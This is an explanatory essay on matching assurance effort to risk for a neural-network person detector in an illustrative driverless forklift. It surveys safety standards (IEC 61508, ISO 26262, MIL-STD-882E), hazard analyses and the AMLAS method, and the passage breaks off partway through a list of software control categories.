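# Matching assurance effort to risk when a safety-related software component is a neural network

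## The principle that confidence should match risk, and what a neural network changes

Safety engineering means finding the ways a technical system could hurt people and making them acceptably unlikely. Software cannot hurt anyone directly, but it can contribute to harm through whatever it controls or monitors, such as a car's brakes, a drug pump or a cockpit stall warning. *Assurance* means producing evidence and argument that a system, or one component of it, is safe enough. Engineers often present this as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

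Engineers could spend almost any amount of time and money on assurance, so they need a rule for how much to do. The usual rule is that the more a piece of software contributes to the risk of the whole system, the more confidence its developers must establish in it. Engineers developed this rule around programs that people write line by line. It is harder to apply to a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, because several of the standard ways of gaining confidence do not work on one.

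The example used here is an invented driverless forklift in a warehouse, and all figures given for it are illustrative. A neural network detects people near the vehicle's path in camera images, and the vehicle then slows down or steers away. A separate laser scanner stops the vehicle if anything comes too close. The network and its fixed interface to the rest of the vehicle form a *neural-network component*, a trained model that engineers treat as one part of a larger system.

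### The 4+1 principles

Software safety standards, such as DO-178C in avionics, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 across industries, differ in vocabulary and requirements. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and Kelly of the University of York argued that the same few ideas underlie all of them. They listed four principles, plus one that governs how thoroughly developers must establish the other four. They illustrated the four mostly with past failures.

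1. Define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. A *hazard* is a system state or event that can lead to harm. The requirements have to name specific failures, since a general demand for correct software can leave out the failure that matters. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient, had a fault called key bounce: the software read one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100.
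2. Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail. On the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, the software was supposed to keep the spoilers and thrust reversers off until the aircraft was on the ground. In detail, "on the ground" meant more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, on one gear, with its wheel sliding on water. Neither condition held, the braking did not activate, and two people died. The software had met its detailed requirements exactly.
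3. Show that the software satisfies the requirements. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early. Testing had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.
4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not anticipate. In 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth gave its crew spurious warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. When a backup accelerometer failed, the software had gone back to using one that had been faulty for four years, because a restart wiped out the record of the fault.

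The "+1" principle is that the confidence developers establish in meeting the other four must match the software's contribution to system risk. *Confidence* means how strongly the evidence justifies believing a safety claim. The four principles apply to every safety-related program, but the amount and rigour of the evidence for meeting them can vary widely. Under the extra principle, developers direct most of their effort to where it reduces risk the most.

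Hawkins and colleagues compare the Boeing 777's primary flight computer with the reactor protection at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain. The flight computer is the single source of control in pitch, roll and yaw. If it fails, the crew can lose the aircraft, and there is no further safeguard. Its developers therefore had to reach the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy and evidence that included mathematical proofs. Sizewell B has a computerised protection system and, behind it, a second system made of hard-wired circuits. The protection as a whole also had to reach the highest level, but the computerised part needed less assurance than it would have needed alone, because the hard-wired part protects the reactor if the computerised part fails. The backup explains the difference between the two cases, since a reactor accident is hardly a smaller harm than the loss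 of an airliner.

That discount depends on the judgement that the two protection systems fail independently. If that judgement were wrong, the computerised system would carry more of the risk than assumed, and the evidence for it would be too weak. Hawkins and colleagues concede that such judgements are not always straightforward. They mention unmanned aircraft, where there has been much debate about both the overall risk and the software's part in it.

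### Severity, contribution and confidence

People often run three quantities together when they call a component "safety-critical", and the principle only makes sense with the three apart.

Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. A loaded forklift that hits someone can kill them, whatever the properties of the detector.

*Risk contribution* is the share of system risk that arises from the component's errors, given everything else that can prevent those errors from causing harm. If the laser scanner reliably stops the vehicle whenever the network misses a person, the network contributes little to the risk of a death, even if it detects people poorly.

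Confidence here means how strongly the evidence supports what engineers believe about that contribution. A component can be safe even when the evidence is too weak to show it.

Suppose the warehouse operator has to choose between two detectors. Engineers have tested the first on 20,000 encounters with people, recorded in this warehouse across all its aisles, shifts and lighting conditions, and it missed the person about once in 100. The supplier of the second quotes one miss in 10,000, measured at another site, and does not explain how it chose the test images. If the supplier's figure holds, the second detector contributes roughly a hundredth as much to the risk as the first, given the same severity and the same scanner in front of it. But the operator has good reason to be confident in the first detector's mediocre figure and little reason to be confident in the supplier's.

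The two detectors need different remedies. The first needs better detection or a stronger safeguard behind it, because more testing would give a more exact number without making the forklift any safer. The second may need no change, only evidence from the place where it will work. An operator with a single score for "safety" could easily spend money on the wrong remedy.

The distinction also affects how developers document their safety arguments. In a companion paper, *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly call for a separate confidence argument beside the main safety argument. The main argument gives the reasons for thinking the software is safe, while the confidence argument explains why the main argument and its evidence can be trusted. The confidence argument also sets out the sources of uncertainty, with numbers where possible.

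### Why engineers grade the effort

A uniform standard would be too strict for some components or too lax for others. One strict enough for the 777's flight computer would require mathematical proofs for the forklift's battery display, while one suited to the display would require almost no evidence for the person detector. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that for software in general, near-perfection often costs more than it is worth, because people can handle or ignore many failures for less than it would cost to prevent them. She arranges applications along two axes, the consequences of failure and the degree of automation, with more automation meaning a smaller chance that a person notices a problem and steps in. The confidence required rises along both. An older chapter on dependable software, the US National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations*, applies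 the same reasoning within a single system, whose different properties can warrant different levels of assurance. Shaw also warns that products that work well tend to acquire new duties. If the warehouse operator comes to trust the detector and lets the forklift drive faster because of it, evidence that was adequate at the old speed may no longer be adequate.

### What a neural network changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In the forklift, its input is a camera image, represented as a list of pixel values (over six million for one high-definition frame). Its output is a set of boxes marking where people are, which it computes without any human-written rules for what a person looks like.

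Developers instead use supervised learning, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out in its standard form. Developers collect a training set of pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is the right answer, usually a label added by hand. They assume that some unknown function f gives the right answer for every image, so that y = f(x). Training is a search for a function h that approximates f. A computer measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels, a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The developers want h to generalise, which means working on images outside the training set, because those are the only images the forklift will encounter.

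Paterson and colleagues conclude that the established methods for assuring conventional software do not apply to components made this way. That is a strong claim, and it helps to see which of the methods' assumptions fail for these components.

Conventional assurance begins with a written specification, and testers check the code against it. The detector has no such specification at the level where it operates, because nobody can define a person in terms of pixel values, so the training data takes its place. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this specification will always be incomplete, because developers cannot collect every possible combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get an output between their labels. Written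 specifications have gaps too. The Warsaw accident resulted from one, and Shaw considers incompleteness a normal feature of specifications in practice. But an engineer can read a written specification and ask about the missing case, whereas it is much harder to notice that 100,000 warehouse images include nobody crouching behind a pallet.

Reviewers of ordinary software also assume that the source code determines what the program does, which is mostly untrue of a neural network. Lennon and Ashmore (2017), in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*, point out that developers could train the same generic network code to do two very different jobs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, similarly writes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The surrounding code still needs conventional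 care. Khlaaf mentions a case in which a coding error produced a "not a number" value that led to uncontrolled acceleration.

Avionics developers trace every requirement to lines of code and every line back to a requirement, which exposes any code that no requirement calls for. A neural network's design can't be linked to its behaviour in this way. According to slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace (2023), neither layers, neurons and weights nor individual lines of code represent design choices that lead back to particular requirements. Structural coverage, the share of the code that a set of tests exercises, doesn't help either. In an ordinary program, an unexercised branch points to a missing test or to code that shouldn't be there. But a typical image network runs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a few pictures can exercise nearly all of its code. Full coverage therefore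 reveals nothing about unintended behaviour or gaps in the data.

The last assumption concerns errors. A failure in conventional software has a definite cause, and developers can remove it by changing the design. A learned detector goes on making errors after its developers have done everything properly. The National Academies give several reasons:

- The image itself can be ambiguous, at a distance or in poor light.
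- The training data has gaps, and the people who label it make mistakes.
- Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones.
- A network can pick up on an accidental pattern. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background.

The report concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers of the wider system must plan for this. It also finds that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods give little weight to rare events. In a warehouse, the rare event may be the dangerous one, such as a worker lying on the floor.

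The 4+1 principles still apply to a neural network, but the work each one requires changes. Engineers can still say which detector errors lead to hazards. Preserving the intent of a requirement depends largely on whether the data represents it. Satisfying a requirement means meeting a measured rate, so "detects people" has to be restated as a maximum share of people missed under stated conditions. Unanticipated behaviour is harder to find because inspecting the design does not expose it. The "+1" principle is affected most. Under conventional standards, developers earn higher confidence by applying more rigorous techniques, although whether rigour produces low failure rates was open to doubt even for ordinary software. In Khlaaf's assessment, many of those techniques, including formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to neural networks.

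Khlaaf doubts that anyone can quantify the failures of machine-learning systems as engineers do for control systems. Without such figures, it is hard even to say what risk is tolerable. The National Academies are more hopeful and would divide the operating conditions into scenarios and measure error rates within each one. They differ partly because they have different systems in mind. Khlaaf was writing largely about general-purpose models, whose risks she considers intractable to assess because the models have no defined field of use. The National Academies remark that a warehouse vehicle can have a reasonably predictable environment. The forklift, with one task in one building, is therefore about as favourable a case as there is for quantifying a neural network's failures. Even there, testing before deployment cannot check every assumption, and any measured error rate will be somewhat uncertain.

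### The principle in current policy

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) restated the principle for AI in a discussion paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors. EASA (2026) wrote that assurance effort should be proportionate to the safety risk and to the degree of reliance on the AI-based system. Reliance is close to what risk contribution measures. EASA applies the idea to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should have a qualification that matches the risk if people rely on its output unchecked in a safety-related activity. The reasoning is the same as at Sizewell B, with an independent check in place of the hard-wired circuits. EASA also writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so a supervisor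 who occasionally glances at a screen probably should not reduce the assurance effort for the network by much.

The detailed rules are less settled than the principle. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, it released a further version of its technical guidance, also as a proposal, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

Engineers first trace the neural network's output errors to hazards, because an error that cannot lead to harm needs no safety evidence. They then rate the network's contribution to risk, usually with an *integrity level* (a grade that sets a required failure rate, the rigour of development, or both), and estimate it in numbers where they can. Next they try to reduce that contribution by changing the system around the network. The contribution that remains determines what evidence they need. They focus tests and data on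 the riskiest situations and judge whether the resulting confidence is sufficient. When the network or its use changes, they must repeat the assessment.

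## Tracing the network's output errors to system hazards

Nobody can list every reason a neural network might fail to detect a person, from glare to a gap in the training data, but the ways its output can be wrong are much easier to list. The forklift's detector passes boxes to the rest of the vehicle, each with a position, a label (on foot or driving a truck), a confidence score and a time. The detector can leave out a box, add one that shouldn't be there, or get one of those four properties wrong.

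Engineers can trace each output error to its consequences without knowing its cause. They still look for causes separately, because known causes help them choose remedies and tests, but they never treat the list of causes as complete.

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) follows the same approach. ECSS sets common standards for European space projects, and its handbook recommends at least a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, engineers go through each component, list the ways it can fail, and work out the effects on its surroundings and on the whole system. According to ECSS, they can do this without knowing how a model works inside, because the analysis concerns interfaces and the way failures spread. The handbook's failure taxonomy for machine learning has two branches:

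- **Function:** the component does not perform its function, performs it wrongly, or performs it at the wrong time.
- **Input and output:** there is too much or too little data, an incorrect value, a value outside the specified range, or a value of the wrong type.

For the forklift, a missing bounding box is a function not performed, and a late box is a function performed at the wrong time. Analysing the inputs also covers problems that a list of bad detections would omit, such as a camera that delivers too few images. But some categories are so broad that a box ten centimetres out of place and a box around a hanging jacket both count as a function performed wrongly.

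Misplaced confidence is also easy to overlook in this taxonomy, because a score of 0.95 on a wrong detection has a valid type and range. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) points out that a confident wrong output can lead to a hazard, while low confidence in correct outputs makes a vehicle needlessly cautious.

### The forklift's errors and hazards

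On average, people enter the forklift's path twice per operating hour (an illustrative figure). Each entry is a *demand*, an occasion when the network must act correctly to prevent harm. The main hazard is that the forklift strikes a person. If the network fails, the laser scanner can still stop the forklift, and the person can still step aside. These are two *protective layers*, meaning things outside the network that can stop its error from causing harm.

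| Output error | Example | Hazard it can cause | Layer that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | No box for a worker crossing the aisle | The vehicle keeps its speed and strikes the worker | Scanner, or the worker stepping aside |
| False person | A box around a hanging jacket | The vehicle swerves towards a real person, or brakes hard and drops its load | For the swerve, either layer. For the load, only people keeping clear |
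| Wrong position | A box a metre to the left of the worker | The vehicle steers towards the worker | Scanner. Stepping aside is harder when the vehicle changes direction |
| Wrong class | A worker on foot labelled as a truck driver | The vehicle expects the worker to keep to the truck lane and passes too close | Scanner, or the worker stepping aside |
| Late output | A correct box that arrives a second late | The vehicle slows down too late | Scanner, or the worker stepping aside |
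| Misplaced confidence | A real person scored below the vehicle's threshold, or a jacket scored above it | As for a missed or a false person | As for a missed or a false person |

The scanner appears in almost every row, so most of the forklift's safety depends on it. But it can't protect against a falling load, because it responds by braking, which can itself make the load fall. If developers lower the detector's confidence threshold to catch more people, they will also get more false detections. That would reduce the risk of hitting someone, which has two layers of protection, but increase the risk of dropping the load, which has hardly any.

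A similar asymmetry appears in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, which its developers built and tested in a simulator. Their hazard workshop identified two kinds of hazard, missed pedestrians and needless braking for "ghosts". They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking was rated somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. Developers who considered only severity would have put too little effort into preventing false detections.

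### When a missed frame becomes a failure

Suppose the forklift travels at 2 metres per second and its camera takes ten frames per second. If the network misses a worker in one frame but detects them in the next, the forklift travels 20 centimetres between detections and probably nothing happens. If the network misses the worker for three seconds, or 30 consecutive frames, the forklift travels 6 metres. A total count of missed frames doesn't distinguish isolated misses from consecutive ones.

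Engineers therefore have to define failure at the level of the vehicle. For the forklift, the network fails on a demand if it has not reported the person by the last moment when slowing down or steering away would still avoid contact. That moment depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes, so engineers cannot work it out from the network alone.

The rest of the system often compensates for brief errors by the network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies a system that warns pilots who taxi towards a No Entry sign. The system processes twelve images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, but the network may miss the sign in up to one image in ten.

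That generous allowance per image assumes that the misses are independent. Pai concedes that they are not, since consecutive images show nearly the same scene. He uses the assumption only to set the requirement, and developers must then test the network on realistic, correlated sequences. How correlated the misses are depends greatly on their cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that rain may disturb each image separately, whereas a reflective car that confuses the detector keeps confusing it in every image.

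Two detectors could therefore both miss people in one frame in ten but pose very different risks. One might spread its misses evenly, so that it rarely misses anyone for long. The other might detect most people in every frame but never detect anyone in a grey coat. The second detector would fail one of SMIRK's requirements, which is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

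Salay and colleagues turn the same idea into a general unit of analysis, the hazardous misperception pattern. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario in which some wrong behaviour would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would cause that behaviour. In one of their examples, a car waits to turn left while another approaches. If the detector misses the approaching car for long enough, the waiting car turns into its path. The same misses would be harmless in an empty car park or if the other car were far away. For the forklift, one pattern might be approaching an aisle crossing at full speed while the network misses a worker in every frame as the distance between them closes from 8 metres to 3.

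### The AMLAS method

Engineers still have to turn such an analysis into requirements they can test a model against, which is difficult. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) notes that the usual measures of model performance are hard to relate to safety objectives, and that requirements for functions such as perception are hard to trace to the training data.

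AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is probably the best-known method for tracing a network's output errors to system hazards. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages. The first two, scoping and safety requirements, connect the network to the system's hazards, and the other four cover data, training, verification and deployment.

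**Stage 1, scoping.** Engineers begin with four documents. They need the safety requirements for the whole system, a description of the environment, a description of the system's architecture, and a description of the component's role and interfaces. The system safety requirements come from an ordinary hazard analysis, which must identify the concrete output failures that contribute to each hazard. Hawkins and colleagues picture the connection as a simplified linear chain of events. For the forklift, it might run as follows:

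1. The model produces no box for a worker.
2. The component reports a clear path for too long.
3. The vehicle keeps its speed.
4. The scanner does not stop the vehicle, and the worker does not step aside.
5. The vehicle strikes the worker.

Engineers then allocate safety requirements to the component, without yet mentioning machine learning or any metric. For example, the forklift's network might have to "report any person in the path early enough for the vehicle to slow down". The allocation takes the rest of the system into account, so the requirements can be less demanding if there is a redundant component that does not use machine learning, or a person who supervises the network or takes over. But engineers must allow for human weaknesses such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

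The system requirements also have to state how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for such criteria:

- an existing system, whose performance the new one must match or exceed
- existing standards for safety-critical systems
- the views of stakeholders such as users and domain experts, based on scientific understanding, law and ethics, experience, or lessons from similar systems that failed.

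For the warehouse, the accident record of forklifts with human drivers seems the most usable starting point. However, a forklift that relies on a network may hit fewer people overall and still endanger some whom any driver would have seen. A more basic difficulty is that society often sets only a vague standard for people, such as driving carefully, and leaves a qualified driver to interpret it on the spot. With a network, someone has to decide during design what the standard means. Hawkins and colleagues expect this to take several rounds of discussion between domain experts and machine-learning developers.

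Stage 1 ends with a written argument that the component meets its allocated requirements in the described environment. The argument includes an explicit assumption that the system-level analysis identified the right requirements. Engineers have to justify this assumption in the safety case for the whole system. If the system-level analysis missed a hazard, the network's requirements would be incomplete too.

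**Stage 2, safety requirements.** Developers now translate the allocated requirements into properties of the model. Paterson and colleagues work through an example with a car that must detect stop signs. They start from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a careful human driver, and consider how many signs the car will meet. This yields a tolerable chance of missing a single sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so they can then specify how many of those frames need a detection. They arrive at three requirements for the component:

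- It must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a sign that doesn't exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The model itself must meet a single requirement that combines all three, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score reflects how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. The model must also reach this score across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

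The single score seems to be the weakest part of the example. A detector could miss more signs and keep the same score if it also reported fewer false ones. The score also measures how much boxes overlap in the image, whereas the safety requirement is in metres on the road. Paterson and colleagues recognise this and expect developers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three component requirements. The 2021 guidance cautions against relying too heavily on any single measure. SMIRK's developers set separate limits for misses, false detections, position error and processing speed, which makes it easier to trace each limit to an output error.

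The last steps of the stage are to validate the requirements and write an argument for them. Experts can review the requirements, or developers can simulate a system that meets them. For the forklift, they could simulate a detector that only just meets its limits and see whether the vehicle ever strikes anyone. If it does, the requirements are too weak, even if the real network performs better than they demand.

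AMLAS also requires developers to analyse the model's outputs in detail and pass any new failure modes back to the system-level analysis. If tests showed that the forklift's detector often merges two people walking side by side into one box, engineers would have to add that error to the table and work out what the vehicle does when the two people separate.

### What the standard hazard analyses add and miss

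AMLAS takes the system-level hazard analysis as given and leaves the choice of method to system safety engineers. The common hazard analysis methods are all older than modern neural networks, and each has gaps when engineers apply it to a neural network.

Functional failure analysis is the natural first step, because engineers can do it before anyone has chosen a network. They take a function, such as "warn of people in the path", and ask what would happen if the system did not perform it, performed it at the wrong time or performed it incorrectly. This quickly identifies the main hazards, but it is coarse and can blur the difference between losing a function and performing it incorrectly, which matters for networks. Pai corrects an earlier assessment of the taxiing system that had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing while every part is working.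 A network that fails to detect a sign produces an ordinary empty output, so a check that the component is running would find nothing wrong.

FMEA adds detail because engineers consider every type of error at every interface. But they usually consider failures one at a time, so they can miss harmful combinations. Unless they specify the duration, a row for "missed person" also covers both a miss in a single frame and one that lasts three seconds.

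A fault tree shows how failures combine to cause a hazard. Engineers put the hazard at the top and work downwards through AND and OR gates. For example, the forklift strikes a person who has entered its path if the network misses the person AND the scanner fails to stop the vehicle AND the person doesn't step aside. The tree shows that safety depends on the three failures not sharing a cause.

Aviation practice leaves software errors out of fault trees, but Pai includes the network's malfunction at the bottom of the tree, as a basic event with a probability. He argues that a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, but inputs occur with certain frequencies in use, so wrong outputs do too. Khlaaf, however, considers fault trees and FMEA unsuitable for measuring how dependable a learned model is or for uncovering new harms. She argues that engineers developed these methods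 for hardware parts that fail at random and at known rates, whereas software and machine-learning failures are systematic and come from the design.

Pai agrees that the network's errors are systematic. His probability applies to a network on a particular mix of inputs, and it can change if the mix changes. He uses the tree only to derive the requirement, not to show that the network meets it. Khlaaf's objection applies more strongly to someone who copies a supplier's error rate into the tree as if it were a relay's failure rate. The objection is weaker against FMEA as ECSS uses it, to list errors at an interface, because that list doesn't depend on why the errors occur.

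Fault trees can also help with the separate task of finding causes. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) considers a self-parking car that might hit a pedestrian hidden by other objects, and traces the hazard down to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, lighting, sun angle, speed and road surface. Engineers can then test whether detection gets worse in fog without knowing what fog does inside the network. In the warehouse, they might look at dust on the lens, dim aisles and reflections from plastic wrap, though such a list leaves out any condition that nobody thought of.

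Salay and colleagues handle incompleteness at the hazard level sensibly, by reserving part of the acceptable risk for crashes that their analysis doesn't cover. They give the example of a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave a residual of 0.6%. This assumes that automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers, which is doubtful for perception errors, so the real residual could well be larger.

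Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of failure. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe five steps: define the accidents and hazards, model who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, find scenarios that could cause them, and derive safety requirements. There are four types of unsafe control action, and the forklift's "slow down" command can go wrong in each way:

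- The vehicle does not slow down when a person is in its path.
- The vehicle slows down sharply for nobody and drops its load.
- The vehicle slows down too late.
- The vehicle stops slowing down too soon, because the network loses sight of a person who is still there.

The last case is easy to miss in a list of detection errors, since the network did detect the person. STPA can also reveal accidents in which no component fails. The forklift might correctly steer away from one worker and block another worker's way out. Or, because the network works well, workers might get used to the forklift always slowing down and no longer step aside, which would remove one of the two protective layers.

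STPA tends to miss the origin of the network's errors, which may lie in data collection or training. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components, and only two modelled the development process as well as operation. They also found that the papers treated each component as the smallest unit, so none analysed the inside of the model. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the stages of development and for individual layers of the network. The development loops seem more useful, because engineers can act on the discovery that nobody checked whether the images included night shifts, whereas it is usually hard to establish what one layer contributed to a miss. Both kinds of loop add work, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes even ordinary STPA as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and mainly a tool for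 safety-critical fields such as aviation.

### General-purpose models

All these methods require engineers to state what the system is for and where it will operate. A general-purpose model, such as one that answers questions about any image, has no defined purpose or operating environment, so Khlaaf considers its risks intractable to assess. Each application brings its own hazards, and there are too many applications to assess one by one.

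Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, since there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf adds that the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different applications.

Suppose the warehouse operator replaces the forklift's detector with a general-purpose vision model. Engineers could keep the table of output errors if the model had to use the same output format and the vehicle discarded anything else. Their analysis would apply only to this model in this forklift and this building. It would not cover using the model to read labels on chemical drums, where a wrong output leads to different hazards.

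The reply works less well if the model can send free-form instructions to the vehicle, because the list of possible output errors is then endless. Engineers could instead move the boundary outwards and analyse the few commands that the vehicle can carry out, such as slowing, steering and lifting. Applying AMLAS to such a model would also go beyond its intended use, since Paterson and colleagues developed it mainly for conventional networks such as image classifiers, not for generative models.

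## Rating the network's contribution with integrity levels and risk matrices

Once engineers know which of the network's errors can lead to a hazard, they grade how much the network contributes to the risk. The grade determines how much evidence they must produce. Several standards include grading schemes, which use different inputs. IEC 61508 compares two accident frequencies. ISO 26262 and the US military standard MIL-STD-882E use lookup tables, but only the military standard includes the software's degree of control. A more recent scheme, in ISO/IEC TR 5469, also considers whether anyone knows how to assure the technology. The grade for the forklift's detector depends heavily on how each scheme treats the laser scanner.

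### IEC 61508 and the required risk reduction

In IEC 61508, a Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4, applies to a safety function, such as "stop the vehicle before it touches a person". According to Khlaaf, engineers first analyse the hazards and decide how much risk is tolerable. Where the risk exceeds that level, they create a safety function to reduce it and give the function a target SIL.

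The required risk reduction is the injury rate without the guard divided by the tolerable rate. If an unguarded machine would seriously injure someone once in ten years, and its owner tolerates one such injury in 20,000 years, the guard has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. It may therefore fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which falls in the band for SIL 3.

| SIL | Failures per demand, if the function has to act at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if it has to act more often |
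|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

People enter the forklift's path about twice per operating hour, so the hourly column applies. If the network had to provide the safety function alone, the detector that misses one person in 100 would fail 0.02 times per hour, which is 2,000 times the limit for SIL 1. Even the supplier's unverified figure of one miss in 10,000 would give a failure rate 20 times the limit. To reach SIL 1, the network could miss at most one person in 200,000.

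*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar gap on the railways. On the Copenhagen Metro, speed control and interlocking (which keeps trains off conflicting routes) are SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3. The paper compares the hourly hazard-rate limits for such levels with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and concludes that AI falls short. That is probably right, but accuracy is measured per input and a hazard rate per hour, so comparing them requires a demand rate and a definition of failure, as in the forklift calculation.

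A SIL also determines how developers build the software, because IEC 61508 includes tables of techniques for each level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that these tables are insufficient for AI. The standard could add tables of AI techniques, but those techniques would have to be as effective at each SIL as the existing ones are for programmed software. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could support such a claim in practice. At SIL 4, developers would have to show that their training and testing measures produce a network that fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

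*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and verify. The entry in the standard's table is narrower than this, since it concerns AI that corrects faults. The paper also names ISO 26262 as the only safety standard its authors know of that allows AI, on the grounds that the standard never mentions AI.

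*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) is more permissive. Engineers set a SIL by treating the controller as a black box, so they can also set one for an AI controller. Each SIL limits dangerous random failures, and engineers normally allocate the whole allowance to hardware faults. Braband and Schäbe regard many machine-learning models as statistical models and would allocate part of the allowance to their wrong outputs. If the forklift's function had to reach SIL 1 and the electronics used half the allowance, the network could miss at most one person in 400,000, which gives developers a clear target but not an easier one to meet.

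A SIL describes what one function must achieve in one system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests a potential analogue in the security levels, such as AI Safety Levels, that developers set for the most advanced general-purpose models. Higher levels also require stronger safeguards, but they are based on what a model can do rather than its role in a particular system.

### ISO 26262 and the three scores

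ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, so it does not apply to a warehouse forklift, but its method is easy to try on one. Engineers score each hazardous event on three scales, which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists:

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- **Exposure** runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
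- **Controllability** runs from C1 to C3 and reflects how hard it is for the driver or other people to avoid the harm.

A table converts the three scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, or into no ASIL, in which case ordinary quality management is enough. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. Only S3, E4 and C3 together total 10, which is ASIL D. A total of 9 is ASIL C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Of the 36 possible combinations, 18 lead to no ASIL.

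The exposure score rates how likely the driving situation is, and engineers assume that the malfunction happens, so none of the scores is the probability that the software fails. Engineers don't have that number, but without it the result depends heavily on their other judgements. A collision with the forklift is S3, and people enter its path often enough for E4. If at least 90% of workers could step aside in time, controllability would be C2 and the result ASIL C. If fewer could, perhaps because an electric forklift is hard to hear from behind, controllability would be C3 and the result ASIL D. The rating excludes the scanner because engineers rate the vehicle without its safety mechanisms. They can split the level between redundant parts later.

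ISO published a separate specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. In a white paper from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) list it among the automotive safety standards for AI-based systems, along with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 deals with performance limitations, such as a sensor that works as designed but can't see well enough.

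### MIL-STD-882E and the degree of control

The US military's *MIL-STD-882E* has a general risk matrix that combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Engineers use a different matrix for software, because the probability that a single software function fails is "difficult at best" to determine. A relay maker can count failures among thousands of identical relays, but most software is specific to one application and has no such history. 882E therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. It defines five control categories:

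1. **Autonomous.** The software controls hardware, and nothing else can safely detect a problem and intervene.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a problem and intervene. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately.
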